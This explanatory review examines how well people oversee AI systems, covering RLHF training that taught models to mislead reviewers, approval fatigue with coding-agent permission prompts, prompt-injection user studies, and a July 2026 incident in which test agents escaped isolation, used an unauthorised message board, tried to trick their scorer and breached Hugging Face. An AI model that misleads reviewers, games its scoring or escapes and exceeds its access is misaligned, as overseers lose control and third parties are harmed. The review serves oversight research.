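A click rate doesn't measure recognition, since someone may leave a link alone because she is busy, or click on one she half suspects. Like a catch rate, it also means little unless researchers know how people treat harmless mail. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) includes both harmless and fraudulent emails, but it asks people to rate their suspicion rather than measuring clicks, because sending real attacks to targets raises serious ethical problems.

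Other recent studies also rely on what people say they would do. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), participants said they would open the link in 36.9% of 1,436 judgements of AI-written spear phishing. They rated messages at the highest of four levels of personalisation 7.6 points more convincing, on a 100-point scale, than those at the lowest, a difference of only about a quarter of the standard deviation between ratings. So personal detail helps the attacker, but a message with little of it may work almost as well. *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024) compared text messages tailored to the same 25 people, who said they would probably click on 28.0% of GPT-4's messages and 21.3% of the human-written ones. With so few people, the true difference could lie anywhere from 3 percentage points in the humans' favour to 16 in GPT-4's.

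The senders of these messages did not learn from each target's refusals. The targets in the two rating studies also knew they were taking part in research, and most of what they saw was hostile. At work, where perhaps one email in a hundred is an attack, Sawyer and Hancock's results suggest that people would miss a larger share of the attacks.

### Answers shaped by their reviewers' approval

Training adapts some AI output to human reviewers before anyone reads it. Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training adjusts the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. If raters sometimes approve wrong answers that sound right, training rewards those answers too.

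*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes reviewers worse at judging a model's output. Thirty-five people checked answers to questions about a long passage. Each answer came with an argument for one of two options, and the reviewer had three minutes to decide which option was right. Ten students with programming experience checked short programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. Both groups judged output from a model before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct verdicts.

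| Task and training signal | Verdicts that were wrong, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Questions, ratings from a public chatbot site | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

The models barely became more correct, but people approved their output 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the top row, reviewers did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the questions both times and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model, so laziness doesn't explain the errors. The increase in errors was widespread, with between 71% and 90% of reviewers getting worse, depending on the task. With only ten students, though, the programming result just reaches statistical significance.

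The trained model's wrong answers had fewer contradictions, and it invented evidence that reviewers found more convincing. Its wrong programs were harder to read, so the students relied on three to five tests of their own, which the programs often passed. Wen and colleagues also trained models that were rewarded for correct output. Those models misled people far less, so the problem came from rewarding approval, not from reinforcement learning itself.

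This can happen even if reviewers' judgement stays the same. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, a quarter are obviously wrong and a quarter are wrong but plausible, and that reviewers approve 90%, 20% and 70% of these respectively. Overall approval is 67.5%, and reviewers accept 45% of the wrong answers. Now suppose training doesn't increase the share of correct answers, but turns all the obvious mistakes into plausible ones. Approval rises to 80%, and reviewers accept 70% of the wrong answers. Only the mix of answers has changed, as in the earlier example with ten kinds of attack.

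In that sense RLHF works like an adaptive attacker, trying outputs, registering which ones pass, and producing more like them. This doesn't require anyone to want the reviewer to fail, since the developers want helpful answers and the model needs no goal beyond the reward. But the adaptation stops when training does, and it is aimed at reviewers in general, so changing who checks the answers offers little protection. The ratings behind the question-answering models came from people other than Wen and colleagues' reviewers, and the model still misled those reviewers. A reviewer might do better with an unusual check that the training signal didn't reflect.

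The absence of intent also makes the problem harder to detect. Wen and colleagues tried a technique that reads a model's internal activity to spot flawed programs. It works almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to sabotage programs, but it did little better than chance on their own models.

The experiment is dated in some respects. It used models with about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. For the programming task, the reward used two simple tests in place of human approval, and these agreed with reviewers' verdicts nearly as well as reviewers agreed with each other. A stronger model can find more correct answers, which could reduce the gain from plausible mistakes, but its remaining mistakes may also be harder for a person to see.

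### How long the cues last

OpenAI released o1 while Russell and colleagues were still running their experiments. Judge 3 caught 93% of one batch but 17% of the next, because o1 used contractions and slang, which the judge took for signs of a human writer. Judge 2 had earlier had trouble with Claude after learning which words ChatGPT overuses. An expert's clue can therefore fail within weeks without any signal to the expert. All the models in the study date from 2024, so the results don't show how well the same people would detect AI writing from late 2026.

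Advice to the public also goes out of date. Dawel's team trained and tested people on faces from StyleGAN, an older family of image generators. ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) says that the team still needs to find out whether the skill works on other generators and how long it lasts. They hope that qualities of the whole face will stay useful for longer than flaws such as a sixth finger, which generators have largely stopped producing. UNSW's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) warns that outdated examples give people false confidence, so those who still look for such flaws may be worse off than people with no method.

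Feedback is the best protection against outdated clues, since a reader who learns that she was wrong can drop the clue that misled her. Milička and colleagues could tell participants the answer at once because they had made half the texts themselves. An office worker who deletes a suspicious email rarely finds out whether it was real. Giving feedback on a persuasive answer requires someone to establish the truth independently. For Wen and colleagues' questions, this took several people reading without a time limit, and for their programs it took an average of 34 tests each. The reviewers had time to do much less checking than that.

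## Experiments in which people approve or check what AI agents do

The staged test with 1,053 paid testers is the experiment closest to the case of the programmer and the thirty-first prompt. Anthropic published it in August 2026, when the company made an automated reviewer the default in its coding agent, Claude Code.

### One dangerous prompt in a coding session

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the research vendor planted the dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The vendor changed only the text of the prompt, so nothing dangerous could run.

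The testers blocked the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. With this many sessions, chance leaves an uncertainty of about two percentage points either way. The automated reviewer, a program that checks each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the program blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the program allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

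| | Program blocked | Program allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the program would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the program alone. If their misses had been unrelated, the testers would have blocked about 16 of the 116 commands that the program allowed. They blocked 6, so the commands that got past the program seem to have been harder than average for people to catch too.

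Anthropic sells the product and published these figures to support a change to it. The company doesn't give a false alarm rate for the testers or the program in this test, so we can't calculate the sensitivity of either.

The study can't distinguish testers who didn't notice the command from those who noticed and didn't mind. A tester who approved deleting files in a practice environment may have judged correctly that she had nothing to lose. Many testers would probably have been more careful on their own computers. On the other hand, the planted command was clearly dangerous, and a competent attacker would try to make such a command look ordinary.

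The planted command didn't depend on earlier refusals, and the agent waited for an answer to each prompt, so the study tested neither an adaptive attacker nor machine speed.

### Approval fatigue

Early in a session, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they blocked about 5%, while the program's blocking rate stayed the same. This is the clearest experimental sign so far of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each permission prompt as prompts accumulate.

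Approval fatigue resembles the vigilance decrement, but a programmer has to answer every prompt, whereas a person watching Mackworth's clock had nothing to do between signals. Approving lets her work continue, while reading the command takes time and almost never reveals a problem. Her threshold for rejecting a command may also rise as she learns how rare dangerous ones are, and a break wouldn't undo that.

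The fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose when to plant it. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through quickly from the start. If so, part of the fall reflects who was still being tested rather than a change in attention.

Interviews support the idea that attention fades. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. The paper warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust. Otherwise, a tool that learns its user's preferences from approvals could learn to allow actions the user had approved without reading the prompts.

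Some users stop reviewing agents' actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 user reports and attributes 80 of them to actions that ran under automatic approval. Users who turned on that setting accepted the risk because otherwise they had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) explains that always allowing a kind of action reduces fatigue but also silently widens what the agent can do unchecked.

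### A one-minute game full of threats

A browser game released in 2026 gave a very different result. The player sees an AI coding agent's commands one at a time and has 60 seconds to approve or deny as many as possible. A wrong answer freezes the game for a couple of seconds. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, published on scalex.dev by the game's developer, analyses 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays, about ten per play or one every six seconds.

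The average player missed about a third of the threats, but the miss rate depended heavily on the kind of threat.

| Kind of threat | Example | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious destruction | Deleting every file on the computer | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes | Adding a hidden scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending out data or running unknown code | Contacting an unfamiliar server | 33.4% |
| Reading beyond the project | Opening a file of cloud passwords | 35.0% |

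Players seem to have judged commands largely by how destructive they looked. They were good at stopping the deletion of a whole disk, but 45% of the time they also blocked a routine command that cleared old build files. They blocked a harmless change to an internal download server 59% of the time. More than a third of players (35.2%) caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Another 7% approved everything.

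The command that players missed most often was "npm run analyze", which they approved 64.7% of the time. It uses npm, a common programming tool, to run a script stored in the project under the name "analyze". The name sounds harmless, but the script can contain anything. In the game, the script sent data to an outside server, and the agent's history showed this just above the prompt. Players missed the three commands of this type 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that sent out data or ran unknown code.

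Reading the prompt more carefully wouldn't solve this problem, because the danger is in the script. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives a similar example, in which approving a routine-looking setup script authorises whatever code it contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that most approval prompts in working products show only a raw command on a single line. A programmer could read that whole line carefully and still be unable to tell what the command would do.

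The game's data have weaknesses. Players chose to take part, and the total counts plays, not people, so someone could play again and recognise a threat. scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?* reports that a few players sent invented scores straight to the site, including one that claimed 465 reviewed commands in a minute. Some labels were also debatable, such as the one for opening a shell settings file. Players approved that 45.9% of the time, and many developers keep nothing secret in the file.

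Miss rates fell over the first few commands and rose again towards the end of the game. The developer suggests that players may have tired or may have rushed as the clock ran out. Players made only about ten decisions in a minute, so rushing seems more likely than fatigue.

### Why players caught more than testers

The testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands, while the players missed only about 34% despite working under time pressure. The players knew to expect threats and lost points for approving them. About 34% of the commands the players saw were hostile, whereas each tester saw only one hostile prompt in a session that could include more than 50 prompts.

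The detection formula from the attention experiments shows how much the rarity of hostile commands could by itself raise the miss rate. Take a reviewer with a $d'$ of 1.7 who considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad. If she uses the best threshold for each rate, she misses 32% of hostile commands when they make up 34% of the total, and 92% when they make up 2%. She could therefore produce results close to those of both studies with the same ability to tell safe commands from dangerous ones.

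Neither study measured $d'$, and the two groups judged different commands, so the testers and players may still have differed in ability. But the calculation means that the game can't be used to estimate how many rare attacks people would catch at work, as its developer also warns. The game is more useful for comparing one kind of threat with another.

### What an attacker gains by choosing the command

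An attacker who picked at random from the game's threats would get past players about one-third of the time, the average miss rate, but one who had learned which command passes most often and used only that would get past them 64.7% of the time. The table assumes that each attempt reaches a different player.

| | Random choice | Most-missed command |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds | 34% | 65% |
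| At least one of two attempts succeeds | 56% | 88% |
| Average successes before the first refusal | 0.5 | 1.8 |

This is a calculation from scalex.dev's averages, not an observed attack. Choosing the best command nearly doubles the chance that one attempt succeeds. If the first refusal ends the attack, choosing the best command more than triples the average number of successes, because the attacker also gets more attempts.

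An attacker who tried each of the game's 37 threats once to find the best command would be refused about 25 times. The attacker could avoid those refusals by studying other people instead, and a published ranking of missed commands would be enough. The advantage would shrink if reviewers learned about the trick. It would be larger against a programmer who never looks inside scripts, since the same command would work on her every time.

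### When the agent oversteps without an attacker

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who don't work in the software industry each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, appointments and an airport trip. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the tasks the user had set. The other seven went beyond those tasks, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass.

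In one group, 34 people approved or denied every action, taking about eight seconds per action on average. They blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions. From these two figures, which Yan reports, we calculate a sensitivity ($d'$) of about 1.8. Approval rates varied widely between actions, as in the game. People approved an unrequested call to the airport 88% of the time, but a public post about the user's travels only 21%.

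Another 44 people had help from an AI model, which allowed eight actions automatically and sent the other ten, including all seven examples of overreach, to the user. The users still approved 46% of the overreach. Overreach made up seven of the ten prompts they saw, so its rarity can't explain these approvals.

Many participants may have found the extra actions useful. Yan distinguishes between what the task authorised and what the user would like, and someone offered $12 travel insurance may decide she wants it. The 59.6% therefore measures how well people kept the agent to its instructions, which isn't quite the same as how often they catch attacks. But an attacker could exploit people's willingness to accept useful extras by making a harmful action look helpful.

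The remaining 35 people set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They approved 67% of the overreach prompts, compared with 40% in the group that decided everything case by case. The groups differed in several ways, and Yan added participants to the rule-setting group after the initial random assignment, so the cause of the gap in approval rates is uncertain.

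### Hostile instructions in what the agent reads

In the opening example, an outsider attacks the programmer through text that her agent reads. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks that use an agent against its own user. Each of the 303 participants completed three of nine realistic tasks with a compromised agent. In one task, a hidden note in a job application made the agent favour that candidate. In another, a malicious email made the agent send out private information and then delete the evidence.

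Participants worked with the agent to finish the task and weren't asked to approve each step. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable. Among people who saw only a general notice at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure", and 2.7% correctly described the attack.

Stronger warnings led more participants to notice something. A reminder beside every response raised the share to 20%, and an alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output looked suspicious raised it to 25%. The alert helped most when people could easily check the result. It raised the share from about 10% to 50% in a web search task, but only from 9% to 15% in the email task. Some participants took the warnings as evidence that the system was well protected, and people who missed an attack often trusted the agent more afterwards.

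These rates are less precise than they look. Every task contained an attack, so the study could not measure false alarms, and people counted as noticing the attack even if they were unsure about something unrelated. The paper also gives conflicting group sizes, with about 100 people per warning in one set and 183, 60 and 60 in the other. Li and colleagues conclude that technical experts were more vulnerable than others, but with the general notice, 6.8% of experts and 9.6% of the rest counted as noticing, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

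Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, asked 22 people to watch an agent use websites with manipulative designs, such as consent boxes ticked in advance. The participants could step in at any time, but the agent did not wait for their approval. Their oversight helped the agent avoid more of the traps. But they tended to focus on the agent's current step and overlook the rest of the page, and they often missed actions because the display changed so quickly. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice, which left them less attention for the website.

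### Checking work after the agent has finished

Many people prefer to leave an agent running and check the result later. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this kind of checking, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent operated a web browser and recorded its steps in text and screenshots.

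In the first study, participants had the agent order a pizza, list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. They could correct the agent as it worked, but one of nine completed pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations were wrong. In six of those calculations, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and had estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

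The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between formats, so the comparison is rough. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and the flowchart emphasises that process.

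For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full record in a new display. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the original display for four and the new one for the other four. The counts below are calculated from the published averages.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
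| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The new display didn't help people catch any more errors. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people no longer rejected. They did find errors faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271.

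The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original display, people felt less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so a supervisor could have used low confidence to choose which answers to check again. With the new display, that difference disappeared. This may be because the checklist showed a green tick for every requirement the agent claimed to have met. But the sample is very small, and the true rise in confidence when people accepted wrong answers could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large.

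### Errors that pass the tests

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) began with interviews of 12 regular users of AI. Several said they had realised they weren't checking properly only after something went wrong, such as an assistant citing an article that didn't exist. The researchers then tested whether people would find errors without such an obvious sign.

Thirty-six people who knew Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The researchers told them that the supplied tests covered only basic functionality. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the tests in two others. In the remaining two, it contained a defect that the tests didn't catch. In one of these, the code ignored refunds when it calculated a customer's balance. Running the supplied example again wouldn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund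 would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Step reached | Attempts, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more participants fixed the defect another way, bringing the total to 28. Nearly everyone did some extra checking, so a record of whether people had checked would have looked reassuring. The most common failure was a check that was too general, such as asking the agent to look over its own code. In five attempts, the participant misread evidence that was on the screen.

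Confidence was a poor indicator of success here too, as participants rated 34 of the 43 failed attempts (79%) at 4 or 5 out of 5 for confidence that the solution met every requirement. Time spent was a better indicator. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. More experienced programmers did better. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

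Success also depended on the defect. Participants fixed the easiest one in 75% of attempts and the hardest in 8%, with about a dozen attempts at each.

After the first three tasks, participants saw their results, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks were better targeted. Practice may have helped, but they had also learned that code could pass the tests and still be wrong.

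A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they completed a correct task in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. If the effect is real, an attacker would have a better chance after a visible mistake by waiting until the agent had done something right.

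### Threats that respond to a refusal

None of these experiments included a threat that changed in response to the reviewer. Li and colleagues leave attacks that learn a user's habits to future research. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) proposes a new kind of approval prompt. It also leaves adaptive attackers to future research, as well as measuring how many attacks people catch with the prompt and how tired of it they become.

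An agent can react to a refusal even if no attacker is involved. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another way to proceed after a user denies a request. A reviewer may therefore have to recognise the same harmful result in several different commands. If each version independently had a one-third chance of approval, an agent that tried three would get at least one approved about 70% of the time.

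Researchers could test this by adding a second planted command to the vendor's method. Half the testers who refused the first command would get one that avoids whatever gave the first away, and the other half would get one chosen at random. The difference in approval rates between the two groups would measure how much the attacker gained by adapting. With a catch rate near 14%, the study would need thousands of testers to produce enough refusals.

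| Study | Did the threat adapt? | Time pressure | How common was the threat? | Did people expect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, testers | No | None reported | One prompt per session | No |
| scalex.dev, game | No | 60 seconds per game | About 34% of commands | Yes |
| Yan | No | None reported | 7 of 18 actions | They knew only that the study was about working with an AI assistant |
| Li and colleagues | No | None reported | Every task | They saw general or specific warnings, but didn't know the study was about attacks |
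| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | No | Soft limit of 5 minutes per answer | Half of the answers | Yes, they had to judge whether each answer was right |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | No | None reported | Silent defects in a third of tasks, visible failures in another third | They knew that the tests were incomplete |

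## Records from security teams, agent users and incidents

Records from security teams and agent users can show how often people approve requests, what they check outside experiments, and how long real attacks run before someone stops them, but these records can't show the true share of attacks that people catch.

### Alarms that are correct but harmless

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's networks and investigates alarms from its security software. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 centre staff and interviews with 21. The analysts confirmed that false alarms are very common and that someone has to check them by hand. But they attributed most of these alarms to "benign triggers", where the software correctly detects activity that turns out to be legitimate. For example, an alarm for large overnight transfers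 may go off whenever the company backs up its files.

A more accurate detector would still raise that alarm, because the transfer really happened. The analyst has to find out whether anyone scheduled a backup. Even a careful analyst could get it wrong if an attacker copies files at the hour when the backup usually runs. The study relies on analysts' reports rather than a count of alarms, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

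### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Nearly all the commands are harmless, so the rate would be about as high if users read every prompt in full. Anthropic takes the rate as a sign that many users approve prompts without reading them, which may well be true, but the rate alone doesn't show it.

Suppose 10 of 10,000 commands are hostile. One reviewer reads carefully, and another rejects 3% of prompts at random.

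| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 90% | 3% |
| False alarm rate | 3% | 3% |
| Hostile commands stopped, of 10 | 9 | 0.3 |
| Share of all prompts approved | 96.9% | 97.0% |

The first reviewer catches thirty times as many hostile commands as the second, yet their approval rates differ by a tenth of a percentage point. When hostile commands are this rare, approval rates are almost useless for measuring reviewers' attention.

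Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do push back on some requests. But people can reject a plan because they prefer a different design, while they have little reason to refuse a command that lists a folder. The experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence of inattention because the researchers knew that the planted command was dangerous.

Many users also avoid approval prompts. As of June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips them. About 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. Among active command-line users, 49.5% had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly any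 command.

The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that users still see. Their rules have probably removed many routine prompts, so the rest should be riskier on average and more worth reading. In sessions that skip prompts, a hostile command can run without anyone approving it. Some of those sessions may run in disposable environments where little could go wrong, but the overall figure doesn't separate them from sessions on a developer's own computer.

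### How developers and scientists check their agents

Few of the 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* in July and August 2025 watched their agents work, which makes skipping prompts matter more. Twelve used agents every day, and 13 had been programming for at least seven years. Most never looked at an agent's reasoning while it was running, and they tended to notice trouble through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Intervening didn't always help. One developer found that a corrected agent didn't get back on track, so they had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

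The researchers suggest that developers seldom watched agents work because they assigned small, quick tasks and checked the results afterward. Checking afterward makes sense when the main risk is faulty code, since a bad draft does little harm until someone uses it. But it does not protect against a command that sends passwords to an outside server, because the harm is done by the time the developer looks.

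Developers often checked the result quickly too. They treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, accepted code that passed its tests, and skimmed summaries for anything odd. In unfamiliar areas, they tended to trust the agent. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, but could say only that the lines looked legitimate. Others were stricter, including one who read and approved every line of code meant for a larger system.

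These shortcuts save time, and the researchers regard them as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. An attacker who knew about them could also exploit them, for example with a harmful change that passes all the tests or uses a library the developer doesn't know. The study didn't look at attacks, and it relies on participants' accounts of their own work. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

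*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) reports on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across flies, but the agent used one fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted error and was initially counted as correct. The scientists found the mistake only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

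Auditing every run this way would take a lot of time. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The messages came to 7,230 words, or about half an hour of reading at 240 words a minute.

The laboratory's lead researcher had a faster check for a task about walking. A fly's left and right legs alternate, so in a plot of their positions, one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But the plot can look right even when every label is off by one video frame, which happens when an agent moves data between a programming language that counts from zero and one that counts from one. The check works well for the errors the researcher had in mind, but an adaptive attacker would look for errors it misses.

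Users can also steer an agent before it starts, by limiting its access or telling it which method to use. Steering avoids the latency problem, because a limit on file access applies however fast the agent works. But the user has to anticipate what might go wrong. Passi and Singh add that a more reliable agent can be harder to oversee, since people become complacent when it is nearly always right. This fits the experiments on rare targets, though they don't measure it.

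The laboratory cases don't show how often such events occur, and none involved an attacker. The two field studies aren't fully independent because Samir Passi worked on both. He also worked on *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The best-documented incident involving AI agents took place in July 2026. OpenAI was testing whether its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. It had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but they got out. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

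About 1,200 AI agents communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face that nobody had told them to carry out. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that many of the agents involved had received impossible tasks by mistake. The agents were trying to trick the program that scored them, and attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about it.

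It's useful to ask when an incident like this began, who or what detected it, when people understood it, and when it stopped.

**When it began.** According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent first left a message for other agents on May 12, in an internal store of software packages that was one of the few services they could all reach. By May 26, agents had used the store to get onto the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using this message board and some of the forbidden internet access.

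On June 27, a monitoring tool reported that something inside the research network was scanning for ways to connect to other machines. Responders correctly traced the activity to the security test. They also found that agents were using the package store to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

OpenAI doesn't explain that advice in detail, but the alert resembles the benign triggers that Alahmadi and colleagues described. Scanning is normal in a test of hacking skills, so the responders had a plausible and partly correct explanation for the alert. The tool raised the alert and people read it promptly, but they misjudged what it meant.

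The next alert came on July 5, after heavy use by the agents made the package store unavailable. Responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and rebuilt the store with some of the vulnerable routes closed. But the incident response leaders still didn't understand the message board's significance, and the tests resumed on July 7.

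The repairs worked briefly. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on July 6, but an agent succeeded shortly after midnight on July 8. Later that day, agents set up a new message board by a different method. This is the clearest case in these records of an opponent finding another way after a defender blocks the first. Some of the adaptation had probably happened during training, since OpenAI had trained some of the agents while the earlier board existed. It is uncertain whether any agent responded specifically to the repairs, because thousands of agents trying different routes might also have found the new one.

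Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributes the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents and says the company detected it largely with its own AI. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI connected the agents to the leak of Hugging Face's internal information on July 20, about nine days after the leak began. Responders to a separate alert found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored outside the company, and Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials from its own investigation.

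The attack on Hugging Face had ended a week earlier. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents, including all the central coordinators they identified, had finished their runs by the morning of July 12. The attack had also produced little that would help to fool the scorer. Activity fell sharply for those reasons, while no one at OpenAI knew about the attack.

OpenAI did have to stop a second intrusion, this time into its own systems. The monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. By then, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself, and had taken full control of a server. They solved one of their assigned tasks at 17:34, three minutes before the shutdown began.

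The times in OpenAI's report show how long people had between an event they might have acted on and the next serious step.

| Event | Next serious step | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| June 27: alert about scanning | July 4: agents make the package store unavailable | About 7 days |
| July 5, 19:50: responders open a security incident | July 8, 00:06: agents reach the internet again | 2 days 4 hours |
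| July 11, 04:38: a Hugging Face server first leaks internal settings | July 11, 16:07: an agent first runs a command on such a server | 11 hours 29 minutes |
| July 19, 12:03: alert about unusual account activity | July 19, 14:43: agents use stolen credentials to read secrets | 2 hours 40 minutes |

Each of these intervals was long enough for a person to read and judge an alert, and the first two were long enough for a meeting. Individual steps may have finished too quickly for anyone to block, but the attack as a whole didn't move at machine speed. The delays came from deciding what the alerts meant and how serious they were.

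All three alerts arrived on a weekend, and the intrusion into Hugging Face began on a Saturday. OpenAI decided when the agents ran, so the timing is probably a coincidence, but weekend staffing might have slowed the response.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. The details of its response come from its own report. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, but they didn't investigate how the company handled the alerts, and they hadn't seen OpenAI's report when they published their own.

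### Could anyone have read it all?

The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board between the evening of July 8 and the end of July 13. Reading them at ten seconds each would take about 194 hours, or roughly five people working five eight-hour days. Ten seconds is optimistic, because many messages were in dense shorthand. At 40 seconds each, reading them would take nearly 780 hours, or about twenty people working the same five days.

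OpenAI could have found twenty readers if it had known what they should read. The test had launched tens of thousands of agents, but only about 1,200 of them used the board. A monitor who didn't know about the board would have had to look for it among all the other agents' work.

Hugging Face had a similar amount to examine. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian quotes the company's later reconstruction of about 17,600 attacker actions, which Hugging Face describes as executed at machine speed. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily counts, which peaked at 7,677 on July 11. The attacker averaged one action every 11 seconds that day, slower than the eight updates a minute in the easier condition of Sawyer and colleagues' monitoring experiment.

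Watching this attack would have been harder than the comparison suggests. The volunteers compared short lists of numbers for 40 minutes, while a person watching the attack would have had to interpret unfamiliar commands for days. The actions also came in bursts, mixed with the platform's ordinary traffic. If each action took 40 seconds to judge, reviewing those from July 11 alone would have taken 85 hours.

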